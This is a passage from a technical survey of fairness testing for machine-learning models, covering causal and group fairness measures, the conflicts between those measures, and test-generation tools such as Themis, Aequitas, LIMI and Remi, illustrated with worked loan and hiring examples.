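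The condition depends on the choice of the distance measure d. If d ignores the protected attribute, two applicants who differ only in sex are at distance zero and must get the same result, as causal fairness requires. If d is zero between each person and the person they would have been with a different sex, the condition becomes a form of counterfactual fairness.

### When the attribute affects other features

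Counterfactual fairness comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, who define it as

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every output y and every possible value a′. A is the protected attribute, X the other features and Ŷ the model's prediction. The arrow means that the tester sets A to a value and lets everything that A causes change with it.

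The calculation has three steps. First, the tester uses a person's recorded data to estimate the background factors, such as talent or temperament, that the protected attribute does not influence. Next, the tester changes the protected attribute in the causal equations. Finally, the tester recalculates the other features and the prediction, keeping the background factors fixed.

Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one racial group prefer red cars too, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. Suppose A is 1 for members of that group and 0 for others, U is aggressiveness, X is the preference for red cars, and Y is the accident rate, with

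X = 2A + U and Y = 3U

The insurer can observe A and X but not U. If half of all drivers belong to the group, and U has a mean and variance of 1 in both groups, then the best linear prediction from X alone is 1.5X. The best prediction from X and A is 3X − 6A, which equals 3U and is exactly right. A driver in the group with U = 2 has X = 4. If the same driver belonged to the other group, X would be 2.

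| Prediction rule | Original prediction | After changing A only | After changing A and recalculating X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5X | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 3X − 6A | 6 | 12 | 6 |

A model can satisfy either causal fairness or counterfactual fairness without satisfying the other. The rule that ignores race satisfies causal fairness, but it fails counterfactual fairness because it charges this driver more due to a race-related preference for red cars. The rule that uses race satisfies only counterfactual fairness.

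The results in the table depend on the equations. In another of Kusner and colleagues' examples, where a person's neighbourhood also affects the outcome, a linear model that uses both race and neighbourhood is not counterfactually fair. The causal test does not account for gender's influence on other features of a loan application, which *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) calls a "trivial observation".

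Authors also use the word "counterfactual" differently. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, define a person's counterfactual as someone who differs only in the protected attribute. That comparison is counterfactual by Kusner and colleagues' definition only if the attribute affects none of the other features.

### Comparing groups

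Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for loans, and the bank later has reliable information about who was qualified.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 40 | 60 |
| Qualified and approved | 28 | 42 |
| Unqualified and approved | 2 | 8 |
| Approval rate | 30% | 50% |
| Share of qualified applicants approved (true positive rate) | 70% | 70% |
| Share of unqualified applicants approved (false positive rate) | 3.3% | 20% |

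Let Ŷ = 1 mean approval and Y = 1 mean that the applicant is qualified, and let w and m stand for women and men. Statistical parity requires equal approval rates. Two measures show how far a model departs from it:

Statistical parity difference = P(Ŷ = 1 | w) − P(Ŷ = 1 | m) = 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20

Disparate impact = P(Ŷ = 1 | w) / P(Ŷ = 1 | m) = 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60

Two others take qualifications into account:

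Equal opportunity difference = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, w) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, m) = 0.70 − 0.70 = 0

Average odds difference = ½ [(TPRw − TPRm) + (FPRw − FPRm)] = ½ [0 + (0.033 − 0.20)] ≈ −0.083

TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The model is perfectly fair by the equal opportunity difference and clearly unfair by disparate impact. Unlike the equal opportunity difference, the average odds difference also reflects the fact that unqualified men get loans six times as often as unqualified women. If the bank approved unqualified women at the same rate as unqualified men, it would approve 40 women instead of 30. The remaining gap of ten percentage points would come from the smaller number of qualified women.

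The average odds difference can also mislead. If women's true positive rate is ten points higher than men's and their false positive rate is ten points lower, the average is zero even though the model treats women and men differently among both qualified and unqualified applicants. Equalised odds, the underlying condition, requires both differences to be zero, so a tester should check each one separately.

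Measures that use Y can be no more accurate than the records it comes from. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a city that predicts crime from arrests. If police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, residents there will have more arrests even if they commit no more crimes. Equal opportunity would then compare people by whether they were arrested rather than whether they committed a crime.

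Group and pairwise scores can also disagree because they cover different people. Galhotra and colleagues prove that the difference between groups' approval rates cannot exceed the causal discrimination score if both are calculated over all possible inputs, weighted equally. Women and men then have the same mix of incomes, so a difference in approval rates must come from the sex field. The proof does not cover a bank's real applicants, among whom sex and income may be correlated.

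### Kinds of statistical measure

Chen and colleagues sort statistical measures into eight categories, extending an earlier classification by Verma and Rubin.

| Category | Example of what testers compare |
|---|---|
| Predicted outcomes | Approval rates |
| Predicted and actual outcomes | Approval rates among qualified applicants |
| Predicted probabilities and actual outcomes | Average scores of qualified applicants in each group |
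| Neuron activation | How often parts of a neural network respond to different classes of input |
| Situation testing | Outcomes of a person's nearest neighbours in each group |
| Optimal transport | Outcomes of women and of the men matched to them |
| Ranking | Each group's share of the top positions |
| Multiple subgroups | The largest gap between any two combinations of attributes |

The categories overlap because some describe the data a measure needs, while others describe a technique, a kind of system or a choice of groups. For example, a difference in approval rates between older Black women and younger white men fits both the predicted outcomes category and the multiple subgroups category.

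Žliobaitė's *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (2015) groups measures by what they show. Statistical tests show whether a dataset contains evidence of discrimination, and absolute measures give the size of the difference between groups. Conditional measures give the difference that remains after accounting for legitimate explanations, such as the departments Berkeley's applicants applied to. Structural measures count the individuals affected by discrimination.

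Žliobaitė's arrangement is more useful for choosing a measure, because a tester usually starts with a question. It also puts conditional measures in a separate category, which Chen and colleagues' list does not. But it predates the equal opportunity and average odds measures, both from 2016, and does not cover the internal behaviour of neural networks. Chen and colleagues discuss significance tests separately, as a way to decide whether a measured difference is large enough to count as a bug.

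#### Matching whole groups

*FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) tests models that make yes-or-no decisions by matching women with similar men and comparing the model's decisions for each pair. It matches them using optimal transport, which pairs everyone in one group with someone in the other while keeping the total distance between paired people as small as possible. The test requires no causal equations, and it can find unequal treatment in a model with no sex field because the people it compares differ in other features too.

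The flipset consists of the women whose outcome differs from that of their male counterpart. The positive flipset contains approved women matched with refused men, and the negative flipset contains refused women matched with approved men. Chen and colleagues describe the measure as the difference in size between the two sets. In the loan example, that difference is 50 − 30 = 20 however FlipTest matches the applicants, so the measure gives no more information than the statistical parity difference.

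The separate flipsets contain information that their net difference does not. If every approved woman is matched with an approved man, the positive flipset is empty and the negative one contains 20 women. If every approved woman is matched with a refused man, the sets contain 30 and 50 women, and the net difference is still 20. Paired audits of landlords and employers have the same problem, since a low net rate can hide discrimination in both directions.

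Black and colleagues illustrate this with an invented dataset in which a hiring model uses hair length and work experience. Women in the positive flipset tend to have much longer hair than those in the negative flipset, which suggests that the model may discriminate against women with shorter hair. FlipTest also ranks the features that differ most between the flipset women and their counterparts. In this example, rejected women had much less experience than the men matched with them, and experience influenced the decisions. A domain expert would have to decide whether the employer could justify using experience.

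FlipTest's matching, like nearest-neighbour situation testing, depends on how the tester measures distance. Exact matching is also slow for large datasets, so FlipTest approximates it with a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which one generates examples and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones. On one set of law-school records, FlipTest led to similar conclusions to Kusner and colleagues' causal model. But the methods are not interchangeable, because FlipTest finds associations and cannot show that the protected attribute caused them.

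### How large a difference counts

Even a fair model will rarely approve identical shares of two groups, so testers can't expect a parity difference of exactly zero and need a threshold. The best-known threshold is the four-fifths rule, from the US government's 1978 guidelines on employee selection. Under this rule, a group's selection rate is generally evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. The loan model's ratio of 0.60 would fail. The rule is a guide for employment cases rather than a definition of discrimination.

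Ratios and differences can lead to opposite verdicts. If a bank approves 1% of women and 2% of men, the ratio is 0.50, but the difference is only one percentage point. Approval rates of 60% and 75% pass the four-fifths rule despite a gap of 15 points. The verdict can also depend on which outcome the tester counts. Approval rates of 90% and 96% give a ratio of about 0.94, but the first group's refusal rate is two and a half times the second's.

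Another approach is to use a significance test, as economists do with wage gaps. Chen and colleagues describe FairTest, a tool by Tramèr and colleagues that looks for associations between a program's outputs and protected attributes and reports statistically significant ones as fairness bugs. FairTest also searches for discrimination within subgroups. A tester who checks 100 subgroups at the usual 5% level should expect about five false alarms even if the model is fair. Black and colleagues report that FlipTest can detect cases that FairTest misses.

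#### Permutation tests

DiCiccio and colleagues, whose method Chen and colleagues also cover, use a permutation test. In its simplest form, a computer shuffles the labels "woman" and "man" among the 200 loan applicants, leaves the decisions unchanged and recalculates the gap in approval rates, repeating this thousands of times. The share of shuffles that produce a gap of at least 20 points is the p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if sex and approval were unrelated. Here it is about 0.006, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

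With 20 women and 20 men and the same approval rates, about a third of shuffles would produce a gap that large. The model would still fail the four-fifths rule, but the evidence would be weak. In a very large sample, even a small difference can be statistically significant. If a bank approves 48% of 10,000 women and 50% of 10,000 men, the difference is significant even though the ratio of approval rates is 0.96. A significance test cannot replace a judgement about how much inequality matters, so testers should report the size of the difference as well as the p-value.

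#### Testing models that predict numbers

Li, Park and Dao Duc (2025), in *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models*, note that most research covers models that sort people into classes, and that permutation tests become slow on large problems. They developed a test for regression models, which predict a number such as a salary. It calculates how far people's recorded data would have to move to make the model fair. If the condition is that both groups have the same average prediction and the model is linear, their formula simplifies to

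T = p₀ p₁ Δ² / ‖ρ‖²

Here p₀ and p₁ are the two groups' shares of the sample, Δ is the gap between their average predictions, and ‖ρ‖ measures how strongly predictions respond to the features. Suppose experience is the only feature, each year adds €1,000 to the predicted salary, and men's average prediction is €2,000 higher than women's. With equal numbers of men and women, T = 0.5 × 0.5 × 2,000² / 1,000² = 1. The smallest adjustment that closes the gap gives every woman one more year of experience and every man one less.

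The tester can multiply T by the sample size and compare the result with a known probability distribution, without any shuffling. In experiments on artificial data, Li and colleagues' test raised fewer false alarms than permutation tests. Li and colleagues also found significant gender differences in several models' predictions of students' grades. Their method mainly addresses differences in averages, so two groups with the same average prediction could pass even if one group's predictions were much more spread out.

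Testers can also use the training data as a baseline. If past approval rates differed between groups by 20 percentage points and the model's differ by 30, the model has amplified the difference. Zhao and colleagues proposed such a comparison for image recognition, but Wang and Russakovsky later showed that their measure did not distinguish between different kinds of amplification. This baseline can show that training increased the difference, but a model that only reproduces past discrimination will pass the test.

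### Conditions that cannot hold together

Suppose the bank corrects the loan model so that it approves 70% of qualified and 20% of unqualified applicants in both groups. It now approves 40 women, of whom 28 are qualified, and 50 men, of whom 42 are qualified. The error rates are equal, but only 70% of approved women are qualified, compared with 84% of approved men.

The problem does not depend on these particular numbers. If p is the share of a group's applicants who are qualified, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate, then

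Share of approved applicants who are qualified = tp / [tp + f(1 − p)]

If a system approves the same nonzero share of qualified applicants in both groups, and the same nonzero share of unqualified applicants, its error rates are equal across the groups. But when one group contains a larger share of qualified applicants, a larger share of its approved applicants will be qualified, so approvals are more reliable for that group.

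A similar result holds for models that output scores. A score is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the applicants with a score of 0.7 are qualified, in each group. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its share of qualified applicants. Suppose the bank also wants equal average errors, so that qualified women and men have the same average score, x, and unqualified women and men have the same average score, y. In the loan example this requires

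0.4x + 0.6y = 0.4 for women

0.6x + 0.4y = 0.6 for men

Adding the equations gives x + y = 1, and subtracting the first from the second gives x − y = 1. The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, so the model predicts perfectly. Calibration and equal average errors can therefore both hold only if prediction is perfect or both groups have the same share of qualified applicants.

Kusner and colleagues attribute the incompatibility to two 2017 papers, one by Chouldechova and one by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan. Kusner and colleagues state it for equal opportunity, which concerns only qualified applicants, and predictive parity, which requires approvals and refusals to be equally reliable in both groups. Their version needs another exception. If the bank approves all 40 qualified women and 10 unqualified ones, and all 60 qualified men and 15 unqualified ones, then 80% of approved applicants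 in each group are qualified and every refusal is correct. Both conditions hold even though the model makes mistakes and the groups differ. However, the false positive rates are 17% for women and 38% for men, so equalised odds still fails.

Kusner and colleagues argue that the conflict matters less if the protected attribute causes the difference in Y. If discrimination has left women with lower incomes and therefore more defaults, they propose that the bank base its decisions on factors that sex did not cause. This removes the conflict within their causal model, but the bank no longer aims to predict who will actually repay.

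### Choosing a measure

Chen and colleagues report that AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit from IBM, offers more than 70 fairness measures. Using all of them is impractical, and many cannot be satisfied together, so testers have to choose. Chen and colleagues call for automatic ways to construct and select reliable oracles, which they describe as an open challenge.

*Efficient Fairness Testing in Large Language Models* (2025) studies which metamorphic relations to run first when testing language models. A good order can reveal violations sooner and with fewer resources, but it does not help a bank choose between equal approval rates and equal opportunity as its definition of fairness.

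There is disagreement over whether testing should include deciding what counts as unfair. One view is that this decision belongs to requirements engineering, which establishes what a system should do before anyone builds or tests it. Chen and colleagues write that finding the right measure requires negotiation among the people affected and cooperation between data scientists and decision-makers. But later in their survey they defend treating it as a testing problem, because testers often examine systems that have no formal fairness requirements.

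Each view is right about part of the work. Software could rule out measures that need unavailable data, warn that two conditions conflict, or show whether the same model counts as fair under each measure. But in the loan example, the choice between statistical parity and equal opportunity depends on whether the bank should treat the smaller share of qualified women as a legitimate difference or as a result of earlier discrimination, which test results can't settle. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) similarly calls the choice of protected attributes a value judgement that should not be left to an automated procedure. When there are no written requirements, testers still have to choose a measure, so they should record and explain their choice.

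#### Individual against group fairness

The choice between individual and group fairness raises the same difficulty. Of the 100 papers that Chen and colleagues collected, 46 deal with individual fairness, 46 with group fairness and only 8 with both. Benítez-Peña and colleagues review methods that try to combine the two and conclude that neither is enough on its own. Group measures can hide unfair treatment of individuals, while treating similar people alike can preserve inequality if the features used to judge similarity reflect past discrimination.

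They also explain why the two often conflict. Suppose the bank approves everyone with a score above 60, and women's scores are lower on average. To equalise approval rates, it might lower the cut-off for women to 55. A woman and a man who both score 57 would then get different decisions. A single cut-off would treat them alike but leave the gap in approval rates. More generally, if a model's predictions depend on group membership, any adjustment that removes this dependence must treat some people with the same prediction differently according to their group.

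This argument assumes that people with similar recorded features are similar in the relevant sense. In the car insurance example, the rule 3X − 6A gives both racial groups the same distribution of predictions and also satisfies counterfactual fairness, which is a condition on individuals. The rule treats equally aggressive drivers as similar, even if their preferences for red cars differ. The conflict disappears because the causal equations define similarity differently, and a bank that relied on this solution would have to defend its own equations.

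## How test cases are generated for tabular data

Tabular data consist of records with fixed fields, such as an applicant's age, income and sex. The two-run loan test needs pairs of records that differ only in the protected attribute, and a bank's files seldom contain such pairs, so testers have to create them. According to Chen and colleagues, this is why nearly all generation techniques target individual fairness, even though the field studies group fairness just as often. Testers can often compare groups using records they already have.

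Chen and colleagues divide the techniques for tabular data into three classes. Random generation samples inputs without guidance, search-based generation uses earlier results to choose the next inputs, and verification-based generation uses a logic solver to search for fairness violations.

### Random generation

Themis, the tool by Galhotra and colleagues, is the standard example of random generation. Besides the program and its input schema, the user supplies a confidence level and an acceptable margin of error. To find how often sex affects a loan decision, Themis works as follows:

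1. It picks a random value for every field and runs the program.
2. It changes only the sex field and runs the program again. If a protected attribute has several values, Themis tries them until the output changes or none are left.
3. It counts the input as discriminatory if any output differed.
4. It repeats these steps until the margin of error is small enough.

The margin of error is

z √(p(1 − p) / r)

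where r is the number of random inputs so far, p is the share that turned out to be discriminatory, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If 60 of 1,000 inputs are discriminatory, p is 6% and the margin is about 1.5 percentage points. Reducing it to half a point would take about 8,700 inputs.

The formula fails if Themis finds no violations, because p is then zero, which makes the margin zero however few inputs Themis has tested. Themis requires a minimum number of samples before it checks the margin, but this only reduces the problem. Even after 1,000 inputs without a violation, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%.

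A user can also ask Themis to find every combination of fields that affects more than a given share of decisions. A program with 13 input fields has 8,191 possible combinations, but once one exceeds the threshold, Themis skips every larger combination that contains it. For example, if changing sex alone alters 10% of decisions, changing sex, race or both must alter at least 10%, because every input that failed the first test also fails the second. In Galhotra and colleagues' experiments, this reduced the number of tests for causal discrimination by an average factor of 148. A few systems account for much of that average, and the geometric mean, which gives them less weight, is 26.

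The experiments used two datasets that are common in this literature. Adult contains US census records of about 45,000 people, and models trained on it predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. German Credit classifies 1,000 people as good or bad credit risks. One decision tree, trained on Adult with a method meant to prevent gender discrimination, gave men and women positive predictions at rates only 0.52 percentage points apart. But changing gender alone altered its prediction for 11.27% of inputs, and changing race altered it for 38.4%. Models trained without any attempt at fairness often discriminated less than those designed to be fair.

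#### Possible inputs and actual applicants

A rate of 6% is a share of possible inputs, and these can be very different from the people who apply. Themis picks every combination of values with equal probability, so a 19-year-old widow with large savings is as likely to appear as a 40-year-old married employee. Suppose a model uses sex only when the applicant is under 25 and has savings above €100,000. Such people might make up 6% of possible inputs but only 0.1% of applicants. If the model instead uses sex only for people with average incomes, the share of applicants affected could be far above 6%.

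Galhotra and colleagues call the rate within a particular population "apparent discrimination". Themis can calculate it if the user supplies a representative set of inputs, but it doesn't give a confidence level, because the result's accuracy depends on how representative that set is. A bank that wants to know how many of its customers the model treats unfairly needs this figure. The rate over all inputs is useful for finding faults that current customers don't trigger but future customers might.

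### Search-based generation

Random sampling is slow when discriminatory instances are rare. If they make up 1% of the input space, 300 random inputs give a 95% chance of finding at least one, but finding 10,000 would take about a million. *Automated Directed Fairness Testing* (Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay, 2018) introduced Aequitas, a tool that uses random sampling only to find the first few discriminatory instances and then searches near them for more.

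This works if the model is robust, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change its output. If a model refuses a woman who earns €30,000 and approves an otherwise identical man, it will probably do the same when both earn €30,100. Aequitas uses this in two phases.

1. In the global search, it generates random inputs, tries every value of the protected attribute for each, and keeps the discriminatory ones.
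2. In the local search, it takes one of these inputs, chooses an unprotected field, and raises or lowers its value by one step.
3. It tests the new input with every value of the protected attribute and records it if the output changes.
4. It updates the probabilities that determine which field it will change next and in which direction.
5. It continues from the new input for a set number of steps, then moves on to the next input from the global search.

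The simplest version of Aequitas skips step 4 and moves at random. The semi-directed version learns, for each field, which direction of change tends to produce discriminatory instances. The fully directed version also learns which fields to change. The user sets how quickly the probabilities change. If they change too fast, the search may never reach some discriminatory regions.

Udeshi and colleagues tested six models that predicted income from census records, with gender as the protected attribute. The table shows the share of generated inputs that were discriminatory.

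| Model | Random generation | Aequitas, fully directed |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.18% | 1.22% |
| Neural network | 0.35% | 2.90% |
| Decision tree | 0.49% | 6.65% |
| Fair support vector machine | 3.45% | 70.32% |
| Ensemble of two models | 8.23% | 37.90% |
| Random forest | 8.34% | 34.98% |

Aequitas was also faster. For the neural network, it found 10,000 discriminatory instances in 208 seconds, while random generation took 6,157 seconds. Adding some of these instances to the training data and retraining the models reduced the estimated share of discriminatory inputs by 43% on average (range 22% to 94%). Udeshi and colleagues added only some because the generated inputs don't follow the distribution of the real data, so too many would distort the training data.

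#### What later generators change

Most later generators keep the two phases but choose their starting points or their next steps differently. Chen and colleagues describe the main ones.

SG, short for symbolic generation, first approximates the model with a decision tree. Each path through the tree is a list of conditions, such as "income below €30,000 and savings above €5,000". SG then uses symbolic execution, which treats the input fields as unknowns and solves for values that satisfy the conditions on a path. It covers many paths, and so reaches regions of the input space that random sampling would probably miss.

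ADF was the first of several gradient-based generators for neural networks. Gradients measure how strongly the output responds to each input field. ADF's global phase moves a record towards the decision boundary, where the model switches between approval and refusal and where a change of sex is most likely to alter the result. Its local phase changes the fields that matter least to the output, so that the new record is likely to remain discriminatory. EIDIG speeds this up by calculating gradients less often. It also adds momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next and helps the search escape from places where no small step brings an improvement.

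ExpGA needs no access to the model's internals. It uses a prediction-explanation method to pick records that are likely to become discriminatory after small changes. A genetic algorithm then combines and mutates these records over many generations, favouring the most promising ones.

NeuronFair and DICE search for discriminatory instances in neural networks. NeuronFair identifies the neurons that contribute most to discrimination, then searches for inputs where changing the protected attribute causes a larger change in those neurons' activity. DICE uses information theory to measure how much the output depends on the protected attributes, so it can search for severe cases instead of accepting any pair of inputs with different outputs.

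The quality of the starting points also matters. *Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances* (Ma, Tian and colleagues, 2022) presents I&D, a method that can select starting points for other generators. I&D trains a second model on the same data with the protected attributes altered, for example with "male" and "female" swapped. Records on which the two models disagree are good candidates. I&D checks these records, groups the discriminatory ones by the features that account for the model's prediction, and draws from each group in turn to get a varied set. When Ma and colleagues tested it with Aequitas, SG, ADF and EIDIG on three datasets and four types of model, the average number of discriminatory instances found rose from 1,803 to 3,038.

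#### How the generators compare

Published comparisons usually come from people proposing a new generator, and the new one usually wins. *MAFT* (2024) is informative because it reports only small differences between the best methods. MAFT imitates the gradient-based generators without access to the model's internals. It estimates each gradient by altering the input slightly and observing how the output changes.

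| MAFT compared with | Discriminatory instances found | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Aequitas | 1,369% more | 28% lower |
| ADF | 8% more | 71% higher |
| EIDIG | 6% more | 16% lower |

The differences in effectiveness among ADF, EIDIG and MAFT were not statistically significant. White-box access therefore seems to help little in finding discriminatory instances, at least when the tester can see the model's output probabilities and run it as often as needed.

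*Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) introduces an add-on, CausalFT, and evaluates it with six existing generators on eight datasets. The results without the add-on also allow a comparison of the generators by researchers who were not promoting any of them. In one test of random forests for gender discrimination, the discriminatory share ranged only from 13.9% for SG to 17.9% for NeuronFair, with ADF, EIDIG, ExpGA and a generator called BREAM in between. However, BREAM came first by both measures of group fairness. This is a single test, but it suggests that the choice of measure can decide which generator looks best.

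#### What counts as search

Mamman, Imam and colleagues review 20 search-based studies in *Search-Based Fairness Testing* (2023). They distinguish search-based testing from verification and from combinatorial testing, which covers chosen combinations of field values. Their scheme has no separate class for random generation. They group the search-based studies loosely by the kind of model tested, the prediction task and the type of bias. Chen and colleagues instead separate the two-phase generators from all others.

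The boundaries between categories are unclear in both surveys. Mamman and colleagues treat combinatorial testing as a separate approach but include a combinatorial version of Aequitas among their search-based studies. Chen and colleagues define search-based generation by its use of metaheuristics, which are general-purpose search strategies such as genetic algorithms. Yet Mamman and colleagues cite only four studies that use genetic algorithms or particle swarms, another metaheuristic, and recommend trying more of these methods. In practice, both surveys use "search-based" for almost any generator that uses feedback from the model, including those guided by gradients.

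They agree that individual fairness dominates the class. Mamman and colleagues count only two of their 20 studies as work on group fairness.

### Verification-based generation

A search can miss a violation if it never tests the inputs that reveal it. Verification-based generators instead turn the question of whether a violation exists into a logical formula and give it to a solver, a program that finds values satisfying the formula or proves that none exist.

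Chen and colleagues describe two such tools by Sharma and colleagues, fairCheck and MLCheck. Both treat the model as a black box, so they run it on many inputs and train a simpler, transparent model to imitate it. They then translate the simpler model and the fairness condition into logic and use the solver to search for two inputs that differ only in the protected attribute but get different outputs.

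Suppose the imitation approves men with incomes above €30,000 and women with incomes above €35,000. The solver looks for an income, i, that satisfies

i > 30,000 and i ≤ 35,000

and might return 32,000. The tester then runs the original model on a man and a woman with that income, because the imitation may be wrong. If the solver finds no solution, it has proved that the imitation is fair, but the original may still discriminate.

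Solvers also tend to return similar solutions when run repeatedly. Two later tools address this. VBT-CT adds combinatorial testing, and VBT-X samples more evenly from the possible solutions. Mamman and colleagues consider verification less scalable and more computationally demanding than search. The two classes overlap, however. SG also imitates the model with a decision tree and solves for inputs, but both surveys count it as search because it then explores the neighbourhood of the inputs it finds.

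### People who could not exist

None of these methods guarantees that a generated record describes a possible person. A search that changes one field at a time may produce a ten-year-old borrower. If the model approves the loan when the child is listed as a boy and refuses it when the child is listed as a girl, the generator reports a discriminatory instance, although no bank would receive such an application. Chen and colleagues list unrealistic records among the open problems and note that many generators set no explicit limit on how much they alter a record.

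A second problem is that changing a protected attribute can make a realistic record unrealistic. In the Adult data, one field gives a person's relationship within the household, with values such as "husband" and "wife". If a test changes only the sex in a married man's record, the result is a woman listed as a "husband". The model's training data probably contained no such combination, so its output may reflect the unfamiliar combination as well as sex discrimination.

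#### Staying close to real data

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Imitator*, address the first problem with a generator called LIMI. It uses a generative adversarial network, like the one in FlipTest, trained to turn lists of random numbers into records that resemble the original data. These lists are called latent vectors. LIMI generates many records, runs the tested model on them and notes which latent vectors lead to approval and which to refusal. It then fits a straight boundary between the two sets,

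w · z + b = 0

where z is a latent vector and w and b describe the boundary. The distance from any z to the boundary is

d = (w · z + b) / ‖w‖

so LIMI can move a random vector to the boundary in a single step. For example, if w = (3, 4), b = −5 and z = (3, 4), the distance is 20/5 = 4. Moving four units towards the boundary gives (0.6, 0.8), which lies exactly on it. Because the straight line only approximates the model's real boundary, LIMI also tries a point on either side. It turns these vectors into records and changes the protected attribute to see whether the model's decision changes.

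Compared with six earlier generators, LIMI found 9.42 times as many discriminatory instances on average and ran 8.71 times as fast. The records it generated scored 19.65% better for naturalness. Xiao and colleagues define naturalness as statistical similarity to the original data, such as in how values are distributed and how fields correlate.

This makes a ten-year-old borrower unlikely but doesn't rule one out, because the network imitates statistical patterns and has no explicit rule about age. LIMI also still changes the protected attribute without adjusting the others, so it can turn a realistic record of a husband into an unrealistic one. If the original data contain few older women, the generated records will too, even though a model may well make its worst mistakes on people it has rarely seen.

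#### Changing more than one field

RULER, which Chen and colleagues attribute to Tao and colleagues, relaxes the requirement that paired records differ only in the protected attribute by letting the other fields vary too, within a small range. This can reveal unequal treatment of similar people even when records that differ only in the protected attribute get the same outcome.

However, the looser test can flag a model that ignores the protected attribute, since a woman and a man whose incomes fall just on either side of a cut-off will get different decisions. A tester can check for this by making the same change in income without changing sex. Limiting changes to a small range also doesn't ensure that a record is realistic, because the resulting values can still be inconsistent with each other.

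Counterfactual fairness requires changing everything that the protected attribute causes along with the attribute itself. Chen and colleagues describe test generation for this condition as immature, particularly when several protected attributes affect the same features. They list one search-based study of tabular data under counterfactual fairness, by Haffar and colleagues. By their description, though, its method searches for the smallest change to a record that alters the prediction and checks whether that change includes a protected attribute, without working out how changing someone's sex, for example, would affect their salary.

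*Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to filling the gap. Its tool, Remi, changes dependent fields along with the protected attribute, so that a husband becomes a wife when his sex changes. One example is a small hiring program that considers only years of experience and the rank of the applicant's college, where a lower number is better. The program hires applicants if their college is in the top five or if their years of experience minus their college's rank is greater than −5. In the simulated population, belonging to one ethnic group adds five to the rank.

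An applicant with 13 years of experience comes from a college ranked 16th. Experience minus rank is −3, so the program hires the applicant. With the other ethnicity, the rank would be 21 and the difference −8, so the program would reject the same person. Across 30,000 simulated applicants, Remi found 2,250 such cases. A generator that changed only ethnicity would have found none, because the program never uses ethnicity directly.

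Remi could make the right adjustment because the example included the equation linking ethnicity to college rank. The method therefore helps with logical dependencies, such as that between sex and "husband", but for causal dependencies it still needs the same kind of assumptions as other counterfactual methods.

### Looking for the worst cases

Most generators treat every discriminatory instance alike. Monjezi, Kreinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Testing through Extreme Value Theory*, ask instead how badly a model could treat someone. For each person, they calculate

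ML(x, z′) − ML(x, z)

where ML is the model's estimated probability of a favourable outcome, x stands for the unprotected features, z is the person's actual group and z′ the other group. A result of 0.25 means that the person's chances would be 25 percentage points higher in the other group. Themis and similar tools can show how often or how much group membership matters on average, but an average of 0.05 may conceal a few people who lose 0.25.

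Extreme cases are rare, so a tester may have too few to judge how bad they can get. Engineers and climate scientists use extreme value theory to estimate rare events such as record temperatures, and the same theory can be applied here. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow a known family of probability distributions, much as averages tend towards a bell curve. Monjezi and colleagues use generative models to create realistic records, keep the most extreme results for each group and fit one of these distributions to them. They can then estimate the largest disadvantage to expect within a given number of decisions.

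They illustrate this with a neural network trained on Adult, then apply a common method for reducing bias and test the network again.

| | White people | Black people |
|---|---|---|
| Average disadvantage, original model | −0.04 | 0.03 |
| Worst expected in 1,000 decisions, original model | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| Worst expected in 1,000 decisions, after bias reduction | 0.93 | 0.80 |

The bias reduction cut the average odds difference from 0.05 to 0.02, but the worst cases became far worse for both groups. Across 40 combinations of datasets and models, the theory fitted the extreme results in 95% of cases. Methods that aim to improve average fairness significantly increased the worst-case disadvantage in 35% of cases.

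These estimates rest on few observations. In the Adult example, only 50 cases in each group exceeded the threshold for an extreme result. The estimates are also sensitive to unrealistic records, since one strange combination of values could produce an extreme output that no real applicant would receive. The generative models reduce this risk but, as with LIMI, can't eliminate it.

### What the number of discriminatory instances measures

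Researchers usually judge a generator by the number of discriminatory instances it finds, their share of all the inputs it generates, and the time it takes. *Contexts Matter* (2024) describes the share as the predominant measure for deep-learning systems. All three are reasonable measures of how quickly a tool produces examples, but much weaker measures of how unfair the model is or how thoroughly the tool has tested it.

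The share of generated inputs that are discriminatory is a poor measure of how much a model discriminates. Over 70% of the inputs that Aequitas generated for the fair support vector machine were discriminatory, but Udeshi and colleagues estimated from random samples that only 3.86% of the input space was. The first figure is higher because Aequitas concentrated its search where it had already found discrimination. A bank that reported it as the model's rate of discrimination would overstate that rate roughly eighteenfold, and even the lower figure would not be the rate among its applicants.

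A single fault may also produce many discriminatory instances. Suppose a model treats men and women differently only if they earn between €30,000 and €31,000. A local search can find about 1,000 discriminatory instances that differ only in income if the income field records whole euros, but only about ten if it records hundreds of euros. Ma and colleagues also report that the number of instances found grows in proportion to the number of discriminatory starting points.

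Counting the regions where discrimination occurs, instead of individual instances, would help with this but wouldn't solve it. In the hiring example, Akash and colleagues summarised nearly all of the 2,250 instances in 97 rules, one of which covered 301 instances. Yet all the instances occurred because ethnicity added five places to a college's rank.

A fairer way to compare generators would be to plant several known faults in a program and count how many of them each generator finds in the same time. Planted faults may be easier to find, however, than those a model learns from data. Akash and colleagues used programs with known faults to check whether Remi could locate the source of discrimination, and it did in more than 83% of cases. For an existing model, testers can use both random samples of realistic applicants to estimate how common discrimination is and a directed search to collect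 examples for debugging.

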